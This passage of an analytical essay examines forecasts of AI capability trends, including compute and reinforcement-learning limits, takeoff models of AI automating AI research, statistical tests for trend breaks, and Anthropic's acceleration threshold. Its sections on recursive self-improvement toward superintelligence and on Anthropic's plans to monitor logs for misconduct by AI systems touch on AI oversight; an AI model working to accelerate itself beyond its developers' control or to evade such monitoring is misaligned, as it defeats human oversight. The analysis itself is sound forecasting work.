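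But a forecaster can refit t_c after it passes as easily as METR can refit a doubling time, so the date constrains only someone who has published it and agreed not to change it. Runchey gives no date, because the formula has seven parameters and METR's series is too short to estimate them. Runchey instead promises to drop the idea for this measure if, within twelve months, a competent analyst finds m outside the range or no sign of the surges.

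### Slower growth in computing power

The case for a downward bend often starts with compute, the computing power that companies use to train models and run experiments. Compute has grown exponentially for years, and so has spending on it. If spending can't keep growing at that rate, capability growth may slow too.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this into a dated forecast. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on "effective" training compute, which is the actual training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A. Writing g for the growth rate of each quantity,

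g(Y) = ε × (g(C) + g(A))

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which also need compute, E. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the standard economic model of research, the growth of algorithms then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth of experimental compute:

g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

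Here λ measures how much progress extra experiments bring, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine to give

g(Y) = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g(compute)

The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's. The paper estimates ε at about 0.454 and cites an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those figures, each doubling of compute yields roughly 0.89 doublings of the horizon.

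To test whether ε is constant, they looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic axes, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and about 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. The authors don't treat this result as decisive, because it covers only two families and the largest models show some levelling off.

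To project compute growth, they used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–30 rate after that. In this scenario, compute growth slows from about 2028, and a model with a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 rather than in 2029, as the trend would predict without a slowdown. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the trend would predict. They call the scenario primarily illustrative.

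The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown. If the growth rate halves on some date, a milestone due a year after that date arrives a year late, and one due three years after it arrives three years late. If ε falls as compute grows, as the levelling off at the top suggests it might, the delays are longer still, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

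The forecast isn't due until 2028, but recent data already conflict with one of its assumptions. Whitfill and colleagues treated it as fact that the horizon had grown at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, alongside compute. But METR's January 2026 update showed the horizon doubling more than twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period, while OpenAI's compute stayed on roughly the same trend through 2025. So the ratio between the two growth rates, which the forecast treats as constant, more than doubled for a reason the model doesn't include.

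A one-month horizon means four weeks of work, or 160 hours. That is 3.3 doublings above the 16 hours that METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. At the rate since 2024, 89 days per doubling, the one-month horizon would arrive in early 2027. At the older rate of 196 days, it would arrive in early 2028. Both dates fall at or before the start of the slowdown, so most of the delay would not affect this milestone. The argument that less compute means slower progress still holds, but the trend would now bend at a much higher level of capability.

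### The end of cheap gains from reinforcement learning

A nearer limit concerns reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. When companies began training reasoning models this way, it used a small part of their compute, so they could increase that part very quickly without spending much more overall.

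Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* pointed out in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training could not keep growing as fast as it was. It was growing about tenfold every few months, while total training compute grew about fourfold a year. At that pace, reasoning training would catch up with the total, perhaps within a year, and could then grow only as fast as the total did.

As an illustration, if "every few months" means every four months, reasoning training grows by a factor of 1,000 a year, and its share of the total grows by a factor of 250. If it starts at 1% of the total, it catches up in ten months. Its growth then slows from three tenfold increases a year to about 0.6. If every tenfold increase brings a similar improvement, the yearly improvement from this source falls by four-fifths.

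This argument implies a slowdown from around the middle of 2026, which is also when Ge and colleagues' reasoning curve bends. The agreement is interesting because one estimate comes from budgets and the other from test results. After the break, the trend would return to roughly its old slope but from a higher level, because companies would keep the gains they had already made. Two years of 89-day doublings leave the horizon about 27 times as long as two years of seven-month doublings would have.

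The slowdown hasn't yet appeared in Epoch AI's September trend or METR's November update. But if progress fell to half speed in June 2026, the ECI record wouldn't show it clearly until around February 2027.

Another source of progress could also be hiding a break in the trend. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, mentioned a rumoured backlog of gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which might push progress in 2026 above the trend. Forecasters who date a break by when one source of progress will slow have to assume that no other source will replace it, and companies have strong reasons to look for one.

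### AI that speeds up AI research

The same group, the AI Futures Project, has the most detailed forecast of an upward bend. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts by extending METR's time horizon trend. It then adjusts for limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment, which might bend the trend down, and for AI that helps do AI research, which might bend it up.

The model has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. In the third, AI does all the research on AI and improves itself.

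A fast takeoff from that point usually requires each doubling of capability to take less time than the one before. That depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In some of the model's runs, AI goes from matching the best human researchers to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration stops and further progress has to wait for more compute. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of the automated coder. Lifland raised this to 30% after considering what the model leaves out.

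Whitfill and colleagues exclude this feedback by assuming that only compute limits research. An appendix to their paper relaxes the assumption by adding research labour, L, to the equation for algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) L^α)^λ

They cite estimates for OpenAI of about 0.67 for α, the weight of labour relative to compute, and 0.95 for λ/β. These figures allow a rough check on the feedback. If AI does all the research, experimental compute stays fixed, and research labour grows as A^θ, then the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(αλθ − β). That rate increases only if θ is greater than β/(αλ), or about 1.6.

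In other words, every doubling of algorithmic efficiency would have to almost triple the useful research labour. A company that can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips gets a doubling, and the rest would have to come from each one being better at research. The estimates come from a period when people did the work, so the threshold could be quite different for AI. But the calculation shows that the two groups disagree about how much research labour matters relative to experiments. The trend bends down if labour counts for little and experiments for nearly everything, because compute then sets the pace, but it can bend up if better researchers can get much more out of the same experiments.

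The project has moved its dates both later and earlier. Its April 2025 model put the median for a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the automated coder but somewhat stronger, in 2027 or 2028. The December 2025 model moved it to 2032, mainly because the forecasters changed how they modelled the automation of research, and less because of new evidence about AI. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

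That last change came partly from METR's new results, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. It also came partly from judgement. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months.

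A bigger problem is that the forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing just the one that sets this could move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Small changes in doubling time can shift a forecast by years. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes the same, ten doublings take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months, and infinitely many take 40. If each takes 10% more, ten doublings take 64 months. After two or three doublings, the three cases are hard to tell apart, as are sigmoids with different ceilings. METR's simpler alternative has 8 parameters and reaches near-complete automation of AI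 research in about 2032. Having fewer parameters makes the model easier to check but doesn't make its date right.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had itself concluded that the time horizon was a weak basis for the forecast, because no one knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project added two other starting points, the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it).

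For the uplift forecast, the forecasters assume that the uplift minus 1, which is the part of the speed that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the part AI adds, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part AI adds then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in about May 2028.

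The starting value is the weak point of this forecast. Kokotajlo arrived at 2 by weighing a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4 against a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its own result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. With everything else the same, a starting value of 1.2 moves the date to the spring of 2029, and 1.04 moves it to about the spring of 2030.

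All three starting points gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a fairly small reason, because the same people chose the parameters for all three, the three feed into the same larger model, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have unconsciously influenced its choices. The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so if a government slowed development, a late automated coder wouldn't count against the forecasts.

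### The age of the trend

For forecasters who find all of these models unconvincing, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the present era of AI progress to 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026, and estimates a 22% chance that it ends within another two years.

The figure follows from a single assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose the trend has lasted a years and will last T years in total. If every moment is equally likely, the fraction of its life that has passed, a/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that the trend lasts longer than another x years is the chance that this fraction is below a/(a + x), and that chance is simply a/(a + x). So

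P(the trend ends within x years) = 1 − a/(a + x) = x/(a + x)

With a = 7 and x = 2, the chance is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. It reaches 50% when x equals a, so the median forecast is another seven years. Alexander says the trend should continue for seven more years "on average", but under this formula the mean is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long.

Every trend spends the last two-ninths of its life with less than two-sevenths of its current age remaining. If a forecaster applied the rule at random moments in the lives of many trends, 22% of these forecasts would therefore come true, whatever the trends were about.

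The estimate depends on the start date chosen for the trend. A seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance of changing within another two years. Alexander's own version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape. AI progress sped up in 2024, by both the ECI and the time horizon, so in 2026 the present slope was only about two years old, which makes the chance 2/4, or 50%. If the trend goes back to 2017, the earlier start that Alexander mentions, the chance is 18%. Choosing among these figures requires a judgment about what counts as the same trend, even though the rule is supposed to work for someone who knows nothing.

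The rule also doesn't distinguish a slowdown from an acceleration. The 50% covers every change in the trend's shape, including another acceleration. A forecaster who wants the probability of a slowdown has to divide up the 50%, and the rule provides no way to do that.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people usually ask when a trend will end after it has become spectacular or someone has noticed a limit ahead. And for many things the chance of ending rises with age, whereas Lindy's law makes it fall. Applied to a 90-year-old person, the law would wrongly give an even chance of reaching 180. AI progress that depends on spending may also become more likely to end as it ages, since each further year of exponential growth costs more than the last.

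Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process, and he doesn't claim that the rule beats a good model. But he wants people who reject every model to explain why they don't expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has. It is reasonable to ask this of someone who is sure that a plateau is near. Under the same rule, someone who is sure that the present pace will last ten more years is probably wrong.

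### Breaks forecast too early, and one that came

Alexander's other evidence against early plateaus includes birth rates. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling national birth rates would soon level off. They kept falling, and each new projection started from a lower point and again showed them levelling off. The decline may have stopped in South Korea in the past year, but it continues in Colombia and Chile.

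The other series is solar power. A.E. Hoekstra collected the projections in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Year after year, they showed the growth in new installations levelling off almost at once, but the growth continued. The agency presents these projections as scenarios based on governments' policies, not as predictions, which excuses part of the error but doesn't explain why the projections were all too low.

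In both cases the forecasters were right that the trend couldn't go on forever, but they had no particular reason to expect it to end that year. Someone who predicts a bend every year for twenty years and is right only in the twentieth has been wrong nineteen times. A flattening in South Korea wouldn't make the earlier projections correct.

Alexander chose these two examples because the forecasts were very bad, so the examples can't show how often people call a break too early. To measure that, someone would have to list many trends before knowing how they ended.

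The world airspeed record rose from about 40 kilometres an hour in 1906 to about 3,500 in 1976, and no aircraft has beaten it since. Alexander describes the climb as a series of engine technologies, each improving until it neared its limit and a better one replaced it. A sigmoid fitted as propellers neared their limit would have predicted a plateau just before jets raised the record further, but one fitted to the last generation of engines would have predicted the plateau correctly.

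The last time, however, no replacement followed. Alexander thinks an engineer could have worked out the top speed of those engines, and an economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next kind. The age of the trend would not have helped, because in 1976 the record had been rising for 70 years and Lindy's law implied only a 3% chance that it would stop within two years.

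## Statistical tests for whether a trend has broken

The plateau in the airspeed record is obvious fifty years after it began, but people who follow AI want to recognise a break within months, from perhaps twenty noisy scores. Two lines always fit a series at least as well as one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the trend has broken. Statistical tests check whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

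### A break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a trend break in 1960. It applies when the analyst picks the date of the possible break before looking at the data, such as the day a company changed its training method.

Suppose an index reads 3, 3, 6, 9 and 9 in the five quarters before a change, and 15, 17, 22, 27 and 29 in the five quarters after it. The analyst first fits one straight line to all ten readings by least squares, which means choosing the line that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. That line rises 3.1 points a quarter, and its squared errors add up to 29.6. The analyst then fits a separate line to each half. These lines rise 1.8 and 3.8 points a quarter, and together their squared errors add up to 7.2.

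The last step compares the two sums. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives the formula

F = ((SSE₁ − SSE₂) / k) / (SSE₂ / (n − m))

SSE₁ is the sum of squared errors for the single line, SSE₂ is the sum for the two lines, and n is the number of readings. Here k, the number of coefficients that may change at the break, is 2 (the level and the slope), and m, the total number of coefficients in the two lines, is 4. The top of the fraction is the reduction in squared error per extra coefficient, and the bottom is the remaining noise. In the example, F is (22.4/2) / (7.2/6), or 9.3.

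If the trend had not broken, F would usually be near 1. It would exceed 5.1 about 5% of the time and 9.3 about 1.4% of the time. Because 1.4% is below the usual 5% threshold, the analyst would conclude that the trend broke.

These percentages assume that the errors are independent and equally large throughout. AI data violate the second assumption, because the early scores are much less certain. Epoch AI's interval for Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, is 27 points wide, compared with 7 points for Gemini 3 Pro. Hansen recommends the related Wald test, which allows for errors of unequal size.

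### Choosing the date after seeing the data

The figure of 1.4% also depends on the analyst having chosen the date in advance. Noise always makes some part of a series look steeper than the rest, and someone who looks at the chart first will pick the date where the difference is greatest. Each date considered adds another chance of a false alarm. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

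A break date taken from the news can still depend on the data being tested. For example, an analyst might choose the release of o1-preview because progress seemed to speed up around then.

Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 that analysts calculate the F-statistic for a break at every date in a range and report the largest value. The ordinary tables don't apply to a maximum, and the correct thresholds, which Donald Andrews published only in 1993, are much higher. *Nonstationarity II*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, works through a test in which three coefficients may change at any date in the middle 70% of the series. The largest F has to exceed 4.71 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 2.6 for a date chosen in advance.

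Even Andrews's thresholds are too low for short series. Hansen tested a forecasting model of US GDP with seven coefficients and found a maximum Wald statistic of 27. If the break date had been chosen in advance, the probability of getting a value that large by chance would be about 0.03%. Andrews's thresholds account for the search across possible dates, which raises the probability to 0.8%. Hansen then simulated series with no break and found that 10.6% of them had a maximum at least as large, so the result was no longer significant. The GDP series had about 200 readings, roughly ten times as many as most series of frontier AI models.

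Simulation is therefore the safer method for AI data, and it can be accurate. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes setting thresholds from 2,000 simulated series with no break and checking them on 2,000 new ones. The false-alarm rate was between 4.4% and 5.4%, close to the intended 5%.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, applied this approach to AI. They measured models' skill at designing machine-learning experiments by a "compute multiplier", which is 2 for a model that reaches a human expert's score with half the expert's computing time. They calculated F at every release date that left at least three models on each side, and did the same for 3,000 simulated series with no break. F peaked at 26.5 on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and fewer than one in a thousand simulated series reached that value. The multiplier doubled every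 14 months before that date and every 3 months after it.

They then tested a second measure from the same runs, the quality of each model's final result regardless of computing time. F again peaked in December 2025, at 7.2. With about 17 models, a Chow test at a date chosen in advance would put the probability of an F that high at about 1%, so someone who picked the date from the chart and used the ordinary table would have reported a break. But 12% of the simulated series reached 7.2, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend for this measure.

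Analysts can also test for breaks at dates when nothing special happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a study of how the public responds to AI developments, reports a search for breaks across the 12 months of 2022, four with AI milestones and eight without. February, which had no milestone, ranked first, and the month of ChatGPT's release ranked 11th.

### A penalty for extra parameters

Another approach is to penalise each model for its complexity. The most common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which for a fitted line is

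BIC = n ln(SSE/n) + p ln(n)

where p is the number of fitted parameters. A lower value is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with every parameter. For the ten readings above, the single line has a BIC of 15.5. The two lines have a BIC of 8.2, even if the break date counts as a fifth parameter, so they are still the better description.

Raising e to half the difference between two models' BIC values approximates the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under the other. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is similar but adds a penalty of 2 per parameter instead of ln(n), so with eight or more readings, a smaller improvement in fit is enough to favor a break.

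BIC penalizes the break date like any other parameter. But searching thousands of dates gives a model more freedom to fit noise than adding an ordinary coefficient does, so the penalty can still be too small when the series is short.

### Epoch AI's breakpoint in April 2024

Epoch AI's first analysis of the 2024 speed-up covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but the frontier consisted of only 17 data points. The analysts fitted two line segments that had to meet at the breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for it, and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. Growth rose from 8.3 points a year before that date to 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

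The two-segment model had a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for a single line, and Epoch AI put the Bayes factor at 5.7. That would raise a 50% prior probability of a break to about 85%, and a 20% prior to 59%. When Epoch AI resampled the frontier 2,000 times, the two-segment model had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. However, the result is sensitive to how the BIC penalizes the break date. Epoch AI counted the date as one parameter, and counting it as two would shrink the gap in BIC from 3.4 to 0.6.

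The date of the break is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1. These intervals are wide partly because few models set records before the break. In Epoch AI's table, only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did so between April 2022 and the start of April 2024. Break dates can be uncertain in longer series too. For the possible break in US GDP, Hansen got an interval from 1979 to 1982 with one method and from 1981 to 2011 with another.

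Epoch AI also applied its method to METR's time horizon and found that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, enough to shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, also found a breakpoint in April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95. Ho and colleagues had decided to count an acceleration as detected only if the ratio reached 2, so the result fell just short. It adds little to Epoch AI's result because both come from largely the same data.

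Reasoning models could have caused the break even though Epoch AI's interval for its date ends more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The fit forced the two segments to meet, which can move the breakpoint. Epoch AI's later fit, which lets the lines be separate, has a jump in September 2024. Extended backwards, its new line crosses the old one about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A fit without a jump would therefore put the breakpoint well before September even if reasoning models caused the whole change.

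### Eight curves on four measures

The first analysis compared the break only with a straight line, not with smooth acceleration. Epoch AI's April 2026 study included both, fitting eight curves to each of four measures. The curves were a straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line with a single breakpoint if BIC favoured it, and five smooth upward bends ranging from very slight to hyperbolic. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

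Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on models from the next six months. They then added one more model, refitted the curves and predicted the following six months, and repeated this to the end of the series. A curve with too many parameters fits the noise in the early data and predicts badly, so this method needs no separate penalty for extra parameters.

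Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Some smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The main conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that prevents a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

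A single straight line predicted WeirdML best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that AI companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on working under such conditions. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the study could easily have missed a break.

Cross-validation guards against fitting noise but not against hindsight. Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had done unusually well when it fitted a separate trend line to them. This split is easier to defend than a break date chosen by looking at a chart, because it corresponds to a known change in how companies train models. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of that change, because companies also used more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer over the same few months.

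### What kind of break it was

A significant test result doesn't show what kind of change took place. *Nonstationarity II* notes that Quandt's test also signals a break when a relationship changes gradually.

Later data rule out a one-off jump. If the frontier had jumped in September 2024 and then continued at the old rate, the record would have been near 149 points in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 that month.

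Smooth acceleration is harder to rule out. Growth averaged 8.3 points a year in Epoch AI's first segment, whose midpoint is early 2023, and 15.5 in the second, whose midpoint is early 2025. If growth had kept accelerating at that rate, the record would have gained about 19 points in the year to September 2026. The trend for reasoning models was still about 14 points a year, and no 12-month gain since September 2024 has exceeded 18.4. These figures slightly favour a single change of slope, but the further acceleration that Anthropic measured on its own index from October 2025 favours smooth acceleration. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), the first version of Ge and colleagues' paper, instead describes the speed-up as two overlapping S-curves.

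The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of tasks. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up. The choice of measure matters even within one set of tasks. In Jaffe and Sherburn's results, the same runs showed a clear break in computing efficiency but no significant break in final quality.

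The evidence best supports a lasting increase in slope, together with a jump, in programming and mathematics. It says little about other abilities.

### How horizon estimates affect the bend

A time horizon is an estimate, so the method used to estimate it can change the trend. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and let the data determine how difficulty rises with length. They fitted two versions of their method to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Both versions predicted success on groups of tasks left out of the fit better than the standard approach did.

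The estimates changed most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of which date from the GPT-4 era. Some estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals. These models largely determine the slope before the 2024 break, so errors in their horizons affect how large the acceleration looks.

By METR's figures, the time horizon grew about 1.9 times as fast between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 as between GPT-4 and o1. If a different method put GPT-4's horizon at 2 minutes instead of 4 and left the other two unchanged, that ratio would be about 1.4. If it put GPT-4's horizon at 8 minutes, the ratio would be about 2.7.

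Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. METR's method doesn't assume it, because release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons. They found that their estimates of each model's ability, once rescaled, match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Rescaling can't create or remove a bend, so the 2024 bend is present in the models' estimated abilities as well as in METR's chart, but its size in human working time is less certain.

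### How long a new break takes to show

The detection delay is the time between a trend break and when it can be detected in the data. Suppose the ECI has been growing by 15 points a year and growth suddenly doubles to 30. The gap between the new trend and the old one widens by 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month. If individual scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, and detection requires a gap of two standard deviations, or 4 points, the delay is 4/1.25 = 3.2 months.

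This calculation assumes that the analyst knows the old slope exactly. If the slope is estimated, the fitted line becomes less certain further from the middle of its data. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth after April 2024, 13 to 18 points a year, implies a standard error of about 1.5 points a year. If the middle of the data lies ten months before the new break, the old line has a standard error of about 1.8 points four months after the break. Combining this with the scatter of 2 points gives a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The frontier then has to be two standard deviations, or 5.4 points, above the line, which takes 4.3 months.

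An analyst who doesn't know the break date has to search for it, and searching raises the threshold for statistical significance. When one coefficient may change, the threshold rises from about two standard deviations to about three, according to Andrews's tables.

| What the analyst knows | Gap needed | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Old slope and break date | 4.0 points | 3.2 months |
| Break date only | 5.4 points | 4.3 months |
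| Old slope only | 6.0 points | 4.8 months |
| Neither | 8.8 points | 7.0 months |

The two kinds of uncertainty reinforce each other, because the old trend line also becomes less certain the longer the analyst waits. The analyst has to wait for new models to be tested, since the frontier moves only when one sets a record. In Epoch AI's first analysis, a model set a record about once every three months.

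Slowdowns take longer to detect than speed-ups of the same proportion. If growth halves from 15 points a year to 7.5, the gap from the old trend widens by only 0.625 points a month, and even an analyst who knows the old slope and the date of the break needs 6.4 months to detect it. A complete stop can be detected as quickly as a doubling because both change the slope by 15 points a year.

Tests that search for a break's date are also weakest at the end of a series, as Hansen points out, which is the part forecasters care about most. The usual rule excludes the first and last 15% of the readings as possible break dates, because a line fitted to very few points is unreliable. In a four-year series with evenly spaced readings, a break has to be about seven months old before the analyst tests its date. Andrews later designed a test for the end of a series, which compares the errors in the last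 few readings with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. With 14 earlier readings and 3 new ones, there are only 12 stretches for comparison, too few for a precise probability.

Checking a series after every new reading creates more chances of a false alarm. If monthly readings are independent and the trend hasn't broken, there is about a 24% chance that at least one reading in a year will be more than two standard deviations above the trend line. Online change-point detection addresses this by adding up evidence as it arrives. In the cumulative-sum method, the analyst takes each reading's distance above the old line, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. The analyst flags a possible break when the total passes a set level. For example, if four readings are 1, 3, 2 and 3 points above the line and the allowance is 1, the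 total goes 0, 2, 3, 5. With the level set at 4, the fourth reading triggers an alarm, even if no single reading is two standard deviations above the line. A higher level gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

Ho and colleagues measured both kinds of error in simulations. They generated artificial models and benchmarks, sped up the models' progress, and checked when a fit with one breakpoint showed a large enough slope ratio. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling in speed within two to three months. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did.

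That speed came with many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. At the average rate, if one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method always caught it, only about 23% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, and suggest that sequential testing methods could make the method more reliable.

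## Acceleration thresholds at AI companies

A company that ties safety measures to a trend break has more at stake than a researcher, who loses some time checking a false alarm. If the company acts too early, it spends money on a change that didn't happen. If it waits for certainty, it may act a year after the change. Anthropic defined such a break in advance, and in 2026 it had to decide whether the break had occurred.

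### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In March 2025, Anthropic added a separate threshold for AI that causes "dramatic acceleration" in AI development. The worry is that AI that speeds up AI research could make every other dangerous ability arrive very quickly. The threshold's current definition is in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

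This definition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities improving at "double the rate of progress", meaning two years of earlier progress in one. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration if it continues.

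The policy uses effective compute to illustrate a doubling of the growth rate. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, the same as two years of ninefold growth (9 × 9).

Anthropic would also consider the threshold met, whatever the pace of progress, if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

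Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration is incomplete as a forecast. It gives a size and a baseline, but it doesn't name an index or say how long the faster rate must last. Because Anthropic only has to "expect" the acceleration, it can declare the threshold met before any data show a break. Outsiders can't determine for themselves whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic accepts that it may make sense to add thresholds that are easier to measure.

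Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for misconduct by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, regular tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports that outside experts review. These plans don't include a pause in development. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including security against attackers backed by leading states, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

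### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic measured progress with its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic fitted separate lines to its models before and after a breakpoint and calculated the ratio of their slopes.

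| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint by about ten weeks raises the ratio from just under two to more than four. The earlier slope hardly changes because it is fitted to years of models, but the later slope more than doubles because the progress shown by Mythos Preview's high score is now spread over a much shorter period.

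On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the earlier rate, the 8-point gain would have taken six months, but the two releases were only 61 days apart. Over 61 days, an error of 2 points in one score changes the slope between the models by 12 points a year, compared with 2 points a year if the releases were a full year apart. The figure of 4.28 is therefore very weak evidence of the lasting rate of progress. An analyst who chose the breakpoint because it gave a high ratio would also be searching for a break after seeing the data, which is a further problem.

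The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored back near the old trend. It was 1 point above the line Anthropic fitted through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7 set no record, so the slope ratio doesn't include it. Its score is only weak evidence that the acceleration had ended, because Mythos models are larger than Opus models.

That line rose by 13.6 points a year, compared with 15.5 or 15.7 in the Mythos Preview card. Growth of 28.8 points a year is 2.1 times this newer baseline, so a modest revision is enough to move the ratio across the threshold. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that all the published scores also shifted slightly when Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25.

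### METR's assessment

METR staff then worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to examine the acceleration. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and about 15 interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR but provided its models for free.

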